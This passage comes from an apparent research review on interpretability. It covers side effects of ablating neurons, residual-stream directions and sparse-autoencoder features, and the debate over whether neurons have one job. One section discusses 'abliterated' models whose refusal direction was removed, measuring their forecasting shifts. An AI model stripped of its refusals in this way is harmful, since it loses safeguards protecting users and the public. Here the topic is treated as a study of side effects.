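| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

Ablating more neurons makes the result look less specific by ratio but more specific by gap. When 1% are ablated, the ratio is 4.7 and the gap is 22.8 points, fairly close to the results for neuron circuits in Gemma-2-2B.

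The studies also count damage to related tasks in opposite ways. The easy and hard science questions draw on many of the same neurons. Li and Subramani treat them as separate tasks, so the gap shrinks when ablating the neurons for one damages the other. In a comparison of domains, the same damage would count as part of the target effect. Some tasks within a domain are very similar. The formal domain includes "132 - 129 =" and the same kind of problem written out in words, and seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks share one prompt format.

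The researchers measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways to check whether similar wording explained the results. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than their wording predicted, but the effect was much weaker after the researchers controlled for how similar whole sentences were in meaning. They did not apply this control to the damage from ablation.

For language, using counterfactual activations as the replacement also increased the ratio. In Qwen2.5-32B, counterfactual ablation of language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on other language tasks and 0.4 on other domains, a ratio of 49. Zero ablation lowered it by 8.5 and 0.7 points, a ratio of 12. Counterfactual activations push the model towards the wrong answer, so they do more damage than removing the signal. On an addition problem, they hardly change a neuron that tracks grammar, since both versions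 of the problem have the same grammar. In the other three domains, the two methods' ratios differed much less, and for physical reasoning zero ablation gave the higher one.

Zero-ablating the language neurons is more informative about side effects, because it removes whatever those neurons write on reasoning prompts. Accuracy on those prompts fell by only 0.7 points, but the tasks score a choice between fixed answers, which may not require much grammar. In a single example of free writing, the researchers zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain while the model explained how heat affects a rubber band. The explanation had correct physics but grammatical errors without the language neurons, and correct grammar but wrong conclusions without the physical reasoning neurons. This tests side effects better than a separate set of prompts does, because the model needs both abilities in the same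 text. It would be more convincing if it covered many passages and scored them systematically.

The newer study doesn't address the low reuse of neurons within a task. It sums each neuron's scores across prompts, so a neuron can reach the top 0.1% through large scores on a few prompts or small scores on many. Both studies could therefore be right if a small set of neurons matters across a domain and a much larger set changes from prompt to prompt.

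### Neurons shared by two objectives

In the circuit studies, neurons shared by several tasks are evidence against specificity. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* ablates shared neurons separately to see how much they matter. The researchers trained some reward models to prefer helpful answers, some harmless answers, and some both. In each single-objective model, they selected the top 10% of neurons by average activation on conversations relevant to its objective. About 50% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both, compared with 30% for random neurons with the same distribution over layers.

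They then zeroed three groups of neurons in the model trained on both objectives. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons zeroed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Ablating the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating either of the other groups. Ablating the helpfulness-only neurons barely affected even helpfulness, and ablating the harmlessness-only neurons affected both kinds of task almost equally. A researcher who ablated either full set would have attributed most of the damage to one objective, although it came mainly from the shared neurons.

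However, the groups differ in size. If two equally large sets share half of their combined neurons, the shared group is twice as large as each of the others. The main comparison does not include random groups of the same sizes. The size difference alone is unlikely to explain damage at least five times as great, but the selection method may contribute. Neurons with a high average activation on both kinds of conversation may respond to conversation in general, and zero is an unusual value for a neuron that is nearly always active.

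The researchers also report that neurons for one objective suppress the other. Zeroing the harmlessness neurons in the harmless-only model raised its accuracy on prompts it should answer rather than refuse, from 5.8% to 32.8% in one test. But a model that gets 5.8% of two-way choices right is almost always choosing the wrong answer, and almost any disruption would move it towards 50%. In both single-objective models, zeroing the selected neurons lowered every score above 50% on the eight harmlessness tasks and raised every score below it, a pattern that general damage to the scoring would also produce.

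To test the shared neurons' output more directly, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they copied these neurons' activations from each single-objective model into the model trained on both objectives. They then checked whether the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction, counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, so the same neurons often seem to push the score in opposite directions for the two objectives. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

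The harmlessness result is suggestive but may be imprecise, because two random controls differed by 0.375. One of them, from the same experiment on the neurons exclusive to each objective, scored 0.0 on those tasks.

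## Directions removed from the whole model

A researcher who ablates a neuron or an attention head knows which part of the model produced the signal being removed. Other researchers start from a behaviour of the model, such as asking a question instead of answering one. They look for a direction in the residual stream that accompanies the behaviour, then remove that direction wherever it occurs.

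A direction has no built-in trigger, because the residual stream h has some component v · h along a direction v at almost every token. Directional ablation subtracts (v · h)v, so it changes the model's activations even on text where ablating a silent neuron would have no effect.

### What a difference of means contains

The usual way to find a direction is to collect two sets of prompts, one on which the model shows the behaviour and one on which it doesn't. The researcher averages the stream vectors of each set at a chosen layer and token, then subtracts:

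v = (mean of h with the behaviour) − (mean of h without it)

Dividing v by its own length gives a direction of length one.

This vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose three perpendicular directions in the stream stand for "about to ask a question", "the prompt is vague" and "the text is code". The average stream is (4, 3, 0) on prompts where the model asks a question and (0, 0, 0) on the others. The difference is (4, 3, 0). Scaled to length 1, it gives v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a mixture of asking and vagueness.

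For a precise prompt about code, the stream is (5, 0, 2). Its component along v is 4, and ablation leaves (1.8, −2.4, 2). About a third of the question signal remains, and the ablation adds a negative vagueness signal that no part of the model produced.

The contrast also doesn't show how the model uses the direction on text outside the two sets. For example, the model might use the "question" direction in code to mark an unclosed bracket. Neither set contains code, so the averages would be the same either way.

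Even on prompts like those in the two sets, ablation removes more than the difference between the sets' means. If v · h averages 7 with the behaviour and 4 without it, the means differ by 3, but ablation sets both to 0, a value unusual for either set. Like zero ablation of a neuron that is always active, this risks putting the model into an unusual state.

Mixed directions occur in practice. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) derives directions for warmth and sycophancy from texts that were each supposed to show only one trait, but some showed both, and hardly any were warm without also being sycophantic. A direction can also separate two sets well but have little influence on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that adding a difference-of-means vector fails to promote an answer when the vector does not line up with the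 model's output weights.

### Twenty overlapping language directions

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested directions that overlap heavily. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, read a passage in one of 20 languages and a table that paired four languages with letters. It then had to give the letter for the passage's language.

Mazaheri replaced the stream at layer 39, over the last tokens of the prompt, with the stream from a passage in a different language. The model then often gave the letter that the original table assigned to the new language. It chose that letter 30 to 40 percentage points more often than the other wrong letters, on average, so the transplanted activations carried information about the language.

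Mazaheri then removed one direction from the transplanted activations and measured how much of this effect remained. Each direction was the unembedding vector of a language's name, mapped back to layer 39 with an average linear approximation of the layers in between, rather than a difference of means. The table gives ranges over three ways of pairing the passages.

| Direction removed | Fall in the rate of the transplanted answer, in points | Average length removed |
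|---|---|---|
| The transplanted language | 11.3 to 19.3 | 13.6 |
| The same, made perpendicular to the other 19 | 12.7 to 21.3 | 9.5 |
| Random, scaled to remove the same length | −1.3 to 0.7 | 13.6 |
| Another language, average | −1.7 to 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Another language, worst of 20 | 1.4 to 4.2 | |

Removing the random direction changed the rate by at most 1.3 points up or down, although it removed as much from the residual stream as removing the right direction did.

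The 20 directions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.50. Mazaheri writes that removing one of them therefore "also strips most of every other". For the directions themselves, this is wrong. If u and v have length one and a cosine of 0.5, removing u from v leaves

v − 0.5u

whose squared length is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Removing one direction takes away a quarter of the other's squared length and leaves 87% of its length.

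The statement is more accurate for the activations. On average, the stream had a component of 13.6 along the transplanted language's direction and 9.6 along another language's. If both components have the same sign, removing the first lowers the second by 0.5 × 13.6 = 6.8, to 2.8, a loss of about 70%. The loss is large because the stream has such a large component along the removed direction.

By the same calculation in reverse, removing another language's direction should lower the transplanted language's component by 0.5 × 9.6 = 4.8, or about 35%. Mazaheri found that removing a quarter of that component directly lowered the rate by 6.2 points, and removing half lowered it by 12.5. If only the size of the component mattered, removing another language's direction should have lowered the rate by roughly 9 points, but the average drop was close to zero.

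A likely explanation is that the part the 20 directions share raises every language's name together, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. The result for the perpendicular version of the direction fits this explanation. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, making one direction perpendicular to the other 19 would discard nearly half of its squared length. Removing what remained did as much damage as removing the whole direction.

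Each language is the target in some trials and a rival in others, so the rival rows also measure side effects, such as the effect of removing the Finnish direction when the answer depends on Swedish. In this task, removing one direction had almost no side effect on another language with which it had a cosine of 0.5. But Mazaheri removed the directions at a single layer, from transplanted activations, and scored a choice among four letters. The part the directions share might matter for other tasks, or for recognising that a question is about languages. At least half of the transplant's effect remained after the target language's direction was removed, so something else in the residual stream carries part of the answer.

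### The direction behind derailed responses

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) removed a difference-of-means direction from every layer of a model. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests with a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. On 42 of them, it asked a clarifying question instead of answering, which the study calls a derail.

Jalal-Kamali split the requests in half. He computed the direction from one half, at layer 40 and the last token before the response, and removed it at all 80 layers while the model answered the other half. He then swapped the halves. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

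| Derails out of 50 | No ablation | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second test half | 23 | 5 | 23 |

Removing the fitted direction clearly reduced the number of derails. In the first half, 14 responses stopped being derails and two became derails. In the second half, 18 stopped being derails and none became one. The paper says that the random direction "changes nothing", which is nearly right, but in the first half removing it turned three derails into other responses and one other response into a derail.

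This control is weaker than it looks because ablation can remove different amounts along the fitted and random vectors, even though they have the same length. The stream at layer 40 has a typical length of 12.1 in 8,192 dimensions, so its component along a random direction is typically about 12.1 / √8192 = 0.13. Adding a constant −3 along the fitted direction at that layer lowered the derail rate from 40% to 16%, about the same as ablation did in the first half, so the fitted ablation probably removes much more than 0.13. Mazaheri's control avoids this problem by making the random removal as large as the real one.

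*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls in experiments that add directions instead of removing them. Some control directions come from the same examples with shuffled labels, and others disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real directions moved their target behaviours by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all the controls stayed near zero. Matching the disturbance on unrelated prompts is a good way to test whether a direction has a special effect on its target, but it doesn't show which other behaviours the direction affects.

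That question also remains open in the derail experiment, which measured only derails. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found many effects that a single score would miss. They added difference-of-means directions to three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, each direction had statistically significant effects on 22 to 33 behaviours other than its target, typically changing their scores by 0.20 to 0.25. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007.

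Removing the derail direction in particular could plausibly have side effects. Jalal-Kamali trained a classifier on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had not produced any of the responses. It predicted which requests would derail the large model with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for a classifier trained on the large model's own activations and 50% for guessing. He attributes this result to the ambiguity of the requests. The difference of means may therefore partly reflect a prompt's ambiguity. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, but both halves contained the same kind of request, so a direction that mixed ambiguity with asking would appear in both.

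A useful test would check whether the ablated model still responds with a question about the destination when a user writes "Book me a flight", one of the ambiguous prompts that Ong and colleagues used. If it did not, the ablation would have a side effect on a behaviour very close to the target. Such tests are uncommon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of steering methods that measures fluency, instruction following and the presence of the intended concept, but not whether other concepts change.

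### Models altered to stop refusing

A single direction in the residual stream strongly affects whether a chat model refuses a request. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked what else changes when a model's developer removes this direction.

He compared two publicly available models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with an altered version of each, both made by the same outside developer. The models predicted whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming period. Each model made five predictions for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, or 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in total. All four models received the same analysts' briefs and the same debate between experts. They also gave a confidence level and one sentence arguing against their own prediction.

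Fafuła chose a task on which nobody can do much better than chance, so a consistent difference between two models reflects inclination rather than skill. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, so removing refusals couldn't have changed the results by turning refusals into answers.

| Change in the altered model | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Preregistered, confirmed |
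| Decisions with confidence of 0.45 or less | 0.00 points | −0.15 points | Preregistered, not confirmed |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 | Preregistered, but reported as exploratory |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |

The shift towards optimism is the only preregistered finding that Fafuła confirmed. Its 95% confidence intervals are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. These intervals treat each week as one observation, so they don't overstate the amount of independent evidence. The market rose over most of the period, but that can't explain a gap between two models that read the same briefs. The gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

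The third hypothesis was that the altered models would express less doubt. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of doubt words before the run but did so only afterwards, and the result depends on which words are counted. Both altered models used fewer words such as "risk" and more concessions such as "although". If both kinds are counted, expressed doubt rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

Fafuła was most surprised that confidence rose in Qwen but fell in Gemma. The rise is clear, but the evidence for the fall is weaker. The intervals exclude zero in both families, though Gemma's fall is about one fourteenth the size of Qwen's rise. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%, but he chose that threshold after seeing the data.

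Removing the refusal direction can have side effects on a task without refusals, because the residual stream can have a component along that direction even on text the model would not refuse. If the direction also represents some general caution, removing it could make forecasts more optimistic. The study did not measure the stream's component along the direction.

The study also has no control edit, in which each model is altered to the same degree along some other direction. Without one, the results can't separate the effect of the refusal direction from the effect of modifying the weights. Fafuła compares models edited by the same developer and attributes the reversal to differences between the original models. But the developer's procedure is not fully public, and the two models may not have been edited in the same way.

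In *SteeringSafety* (2025), suppressing refusal also worsened unrelated social behaviours, including sycophancy. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, which is consistent with the differences between Gemma and Qwen.

### Behaviours that stay coupled after their directions are perpendicular

If side effects came only from overlap between directions, making the directions perpendicular would prevent them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Behavioral Couplings* with pairs of behaviours they had deliberately linked.

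Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with a pair of behaviours. One character loves owls and acacia trees, another studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, and a third explains science like a rubber duck and discourages friendships. Training on the documents alone did not make the model show either behaviour in any pair. When they then trained it on examples of only the first behaviour, the second also emerged, but it did not emerge in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

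The same thing happened without the second round of training. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for the first behaviour and added it to the stream at one layer. They then computed the second behaviour's direction, removed the component along it from the first direction, and repeated the test.

| First behaviour → second behaviour | Second behaviour, original direction | Second behaviour, after removing the overlap |
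|---|---|---|
| Owls → acacia trees | up to 60% | up to 70% |
| Quantum mechanics → conquering humanity | up to 90% | up to 80% |
| Rubber duck → discouraging friendships | up to 70% | up to 60% |

In all three pairs, the first behaviour still reached 100% after the removal. Each percentage is the best result from a search over layers and strengths and appears to be based on only ten answers, so the small changes between the columns mean little. But the high rates in the last column are good evidence that overlap between the two directions wasn't the only cause.

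A single later neuron can cause this. Suppose v and u are perpendicular at layer 15, and a neuron in layer 16 reads v and writes u. Adding v at layer 15 puts nothing along u at that layer, but by layer 17 the stream contains u. In the documents, the two behaviours belong to one character, so the model may have learned many such connections. Removing v could break them too, but Hahm and colleagues tested only adding directions.

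*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating either of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly the other appeared in the model's later activations, so perpendicular directions can interact under ablation.

### How far cosine predicts side effects

The cosine between v and u does determine one thing exactly. When directional ablation removes v at some layer, the component along u at that layer changes by

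−(v · h)(v · u)

The first factor is the amount of v in the stream, which varies from text to text. The second is the cosine, which does not measure that amount. The formula also covers only that layer, so it leaves out what later components do with the result.

Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine predicts side effects by fitting a straight line between the cosine of two directions and the effect of one behaviour on the other, then testing it on behaviours they had left out. The cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions explained between 19% and 23%, but the best version differed between models, and picking it required measuring the side effects first. Two separate halves of the prompts gave similar patterns of side effects, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, so measurement noise isn't the main reason for these low figures.

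Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, but the effects of steering may not be. Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. For these pairs, any prediction based only on similarity gets the sign of at least one effect wrong.

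A direction's cosine with the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. Removing a direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction can still change how often a model refuses. Across three versions of the analysis on the smallest model, the correlation between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05.

Predictions improved when Ong and colleagues took later layers into account. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at the steered layer affects activations four or five layers later, and how strongly each behaviour depends on those activations. This method gave the right sign for 68 to 78% of the effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed by steering in general was more helpful for predicting the size of an effect.

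The cosine also depends on the layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for the same two attributes are nearly perpendicular at some layers and strongly opposed at others. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) adds that independent concepts should be perpendicular only under a suitable way of measuring angles, which need not be the ordinary one. Adjusting the angles for how activations usually vary helped Ong and colleagues in both Gemma models, but not in Qwen.

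Some results give more support to cosine similarity as a predictor of side effects. For one pair of traits in *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, as the overlap between the two directions predicted, and the side effect was only 18% as large as the main one. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument and a numerical example in which less overlap between features makes interventions more isolated. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that concepts nearly perpendicular to the steered one may stay unchanged, while entangled ones can move.

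These results fit those of Ong and colleagues if overlap is only one of several causes of side effects. A high cosine is a reason to test a particular behaviour, although Mazaheri's languages hardly interfered with one another at a cosine of 0.5. Hahm and colleagues still saw the second behaviour in most answers at the best settings, so a cosine of zero is only weak evidence that side effects will be absent. Ong and colleagues chose how much of each direction to add, whereas in an ablation the amount removed depends on the text. Cosine alone may therefore predict the side effects of ablation even less well than the 1 to 19% they found for steering.

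## Labels taken from activating text and what they predict about outputs

Researchers usually name a difference-of-means direction after the prompts they contrasted. Similarly, to name a neuron or SAE feature, a researcher, or more often a language model, reads the passages that activate it most and briefly describes what they have in common. That description covers the unit's trigger, but people also use it to decide which unit to ablate or amplify, and the effects of doing so also depend on the unit's output.

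### The input and output sides of an SAE feature

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a stream vector h into a long list of activations, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from that list. The activation of feature i is

aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

and the rebuilt vector is

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + c

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and bᵢ and c are constants. The function σ sets low values to zero, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active at any one token. The encoder vector and bᵢ determine the feature's trigger. The decoder vector corresponds to a neuron's write direction and need not resemble the encoder vector.

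In the invented example below, a feature has e = (1, 0, 0), b = −2 and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and σ leaves positive values unchanged. The last two columns show how much each ablation removes along d.

| Stream vector | Activation | Zeroing the feature | Directional ablation along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |
| (1, 9, 3) | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |

Like zeroing a neuron, zeroing a feature changes nothing where the feature is inactive, even if the residual stream has a large component along d. But a feature, unlike a neuron, is not a component of the model. If the autoencoder takes the residual stream as input, one feature's activation can reflect signals from many neurons and heads, and zeroing the feature removes that signal regardless of which of them produced it.

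### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how often a feature's trigger matches its effect on the model's output. They studied 100 random features from each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they projected the decoder vector through the unembedding and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. Both of their scores use this list.

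The input score is based on the most activating token from each of up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list. If 40 of 50 tokens are on it, the score is 0.8.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, they compute

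P = (1 − r / V) × p

The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it. If the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens and raising the feature moves a listed token from rank 5,000 (probability 0.00001) to rank 2 (probability 0.3), the output score is almost exactly 0.3. Rank hardly affects the score because any token with a sizeable probability is already near the top, so the score is roughly the probability of the most likely token on the list.

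The table shows two of the features they describe.

| | Feature 9508, layer 8 | Feature 8827, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens promoted by the decoder vector | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| "She saw a…" with moderate amplification | A teacher | A girl with messy hair |
| "She saw a…" with strong amplification | "School" over and over | "Hair" over and over |

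Feature 9508 fires on the word "primary", and its decoder vector also points towards "primary". Yet amplifying it makes the model write about schools, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers evidently use the feature as information about the current word to predict the next one. Someone who ablated the feature because of its label might test whether the model can still write "primary", but the ablation is more likely to damage predictions of what follows that word.

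Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Arad and colleagues describe high scores on both measures as rare, and in their plot of one score against the other, most features lay close to one of the axes.

The exceptions often promote words that go with their trigger. One feature in layer 18 has an input score of 0.87, an output score of 0.22 and a list headed by "contact". Amplifying it makes the model repeat "lenses", a word further down the list that is related to the feature's label but different from it.

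The input score measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are the same as the tokens it promotes, so a feature with a narrow trigger can still score low. A feature that fired only on "Titanic" and promoted only "ship" and "boat" would have an input score of zero, although both its trigger and its direct output would be narrow. Features rarely have both high input scores and high output scores, which is evidence that they seldom promote the words they detect, but this doesn't show how often a narrow trigger occurs with an output that only a few behaviours use.

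### How much selection by output improves steering

Arad and colleagues expected features with high output scores to be better for steering. They amplified features while the model continued 50 short prompts, and counted how many tokens from each feature's list appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not change the average significantly.

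That test is somewhat circular, because it uses the same list of tokens for the selection and the outcome. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It combines separate ratings of whether the text expresses the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instructions. The table gives average scores for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.

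| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, earlier AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their selected features score two to three times higher than the earlier AxBench result. Compared with their own rerun without selection, the score improved by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 but only 1.2 at layer 31, so most of the gain at layer 31 was present before they selected any features. They suggest that the rerun may have scored higher than the earlier result because it sampled different instructions or because the language model that grades the answers is unstable.

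Even the smaller gains may be partly due to the choice of concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature also seems to discard its concept, and the concepts that remain may be easier to steer towards. The results still support choosing features by their measured effect rather than by their activating text alone.

### Descriptions based on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing a feature by its effect on the output as well as by its activations. Under this approach, the description of the layer 18 feature above would mention both "contact" and "lenses". Arad and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the quality of explanations based on activating text has, on average, a weak negative correlation with features' causal role.

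The vocabulary channels that Avrahamy and colleagues removed from neurons came from ROTATE, a method that uses only the model's weights. A weight vector that strongly promotes a single concept tends to have high kurtosis when projected onto the vocabulary. ROTATE looks for rotations of a neuron's weight vector whose projections have high kurtosis, and each one it finds is a candidate channel.

ROTATE never runs the model on text, so its channels can't depend on which passages a researcher collected. But it also can't measure how often a neuron fires or what later layers do with the neuron's output. For example, projecting the "primary" feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary gives forms of "primary", but the link to schools appears only when the rest of the model runs.

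### One feature in different contexts

Any fixed description of a feature's effect on the output is accurate only if that effect is roughly the same each time the feature fires. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether this holds in Gemma-2-2B. They removed a feature from the middle of the model in many contexts where it was active and recorded how every logit changed each time.

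In each context, they compared the model's output in two runs, one using the autoencoder's reconstruction of the stream vector and the other using the same reconstruction without the feature. Using the original stream vector as the baseline would have mixed the feature's effect with the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

Ablation always changes the activations at the chosen layer by −aᵢdᵢ, so the change can vary in length but not in direction. If the logits change in different directions in different contexts, that variation must come from the later layers and the final normalisation.

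Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which carry a fixed piece of information such as a link to Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They used questions about which country a city is in to find value-like features, and tasks such as copying random words and applying made-up rules like "every storpist is a stopin" to find pointer-like ones.

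Suppose removing feature V lowers the logit of "France" by 2 in each of 100 prompts where "France" is the right answer. Removing feature P also lowers the logit of the right answer by 2 in each of 100 copying prompts, but every prompt has a different answer. The target effect is the same for both features. But if the experimenter averages the change in each word's logit over all 100 prompts, removing V lowers the logit of "France" by 2, while removing P lowers the logit of each of the 100 answers by only 0.02. P would then seem to have almost no effect, and no list of promoted tokens would describe it.

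The results from Gemma were less clear-cut. Few features of either kind had effects along a single direction. The effects of value-like features were more often confined to a few directions, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. This held across three types of autoencoder.

Most pointer-like features belonged to one task, but a few recurred across several, so ablating one of those could affect other tasks. The comparison between the two roles is uneven because Hoang and colleagues selected the features differently. They found value-like features by searching for a set that could replace one country with another, which selects for a causal effect, but they began the search for pointer-like features with those active just before a correct answer. The sets also differ greatly in size, with 4 to 78 features for each copying or rule task and at least 2,828 for the question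 about countries. The selection could therefore explain some of the difference in how scattered the effects were.

### Whether most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, started a public dispute about how far activating text can explain neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers have wrongly regarded most neurons as arbitrary mixtures of concepts. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron that can be strongly positive or strongly negative has two poles.

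"Job" could mean what a neuron detects or what it does for the rest of the model. Cammarata's footnote on the estimate suggests that the audit mainly judged activating text. He says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down the activation range the rater looks. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He adds that some apparently unrelated passages for this neuron had "boat" as their next word, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

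A tool that ignores the following word can't have measured the neuron's effect on that word. A neuron that reliably fires before "boat" might raise or lower the probability of "boat", as we saw with the different neurons that fire before "review". The 90% figure therefore probably estimates how many poles have a coherent trigger, and is little evidence of their output specificity.

The 90% figure is also far higher than earlier estimates. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The newsletter writer thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, and according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model have one main meaning. The sampling error for 500 neurons is only about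 four percentage points either way, so most of the difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools or a different standard for what counts as one meaning.

### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought that the essay's standard for a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of its examples still looked like mixtures. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

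One disputed case is a well-known neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Some of his other reinterpretations are quite persuasive. For example, thezvi quotes his description of a neuron that fired on "pr" and also on encoded web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain words with "pr". However, a determined reader can find a common theme in many sets of passages, so it would help to know how often the people interpreting a neuron also find one in passages drawn from two unrelated neurons.

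Ablating the cat and car neuron removes the same signal from images of cats and cars, so the dispute over whether it has one function or two makes little difference to the effect of ablation. The bed and snow detectors in scene classifiers also had triggers that fit a short description, and ablating them lowered accuracy on several classes.

According to Hindustan Times, Nanda is also concerned that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires with another neuron. Even a perfect description of the neuron's trigger wouldn't resolve this concern, because it is about outputs.

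Cammarata anticipates the argument about definitions in his essay. He thinks that where researchers set the threshold for "one thing" matters little, and that why several things share a neuron matters more. He proposes that a neuron usually starts with one thing and comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller response in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-authored. They concede that some neurons combine unrelated functions, but they judge this by a neuron's connections rather than by whether its activating passages share a theme. They trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then group these connections into modes. Most of the neurons they studied had only one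 mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This evidence covers both inputs and outputs, but it comes from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it doesn't directly confirm the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token where the neuron fired strongly. These predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture the trigger. But the predictions supply only a(x), which the model containing the neuron still multiplies by the real write direction, so a description could do well on this test without containing any correct information about the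 output.

### Weak activations

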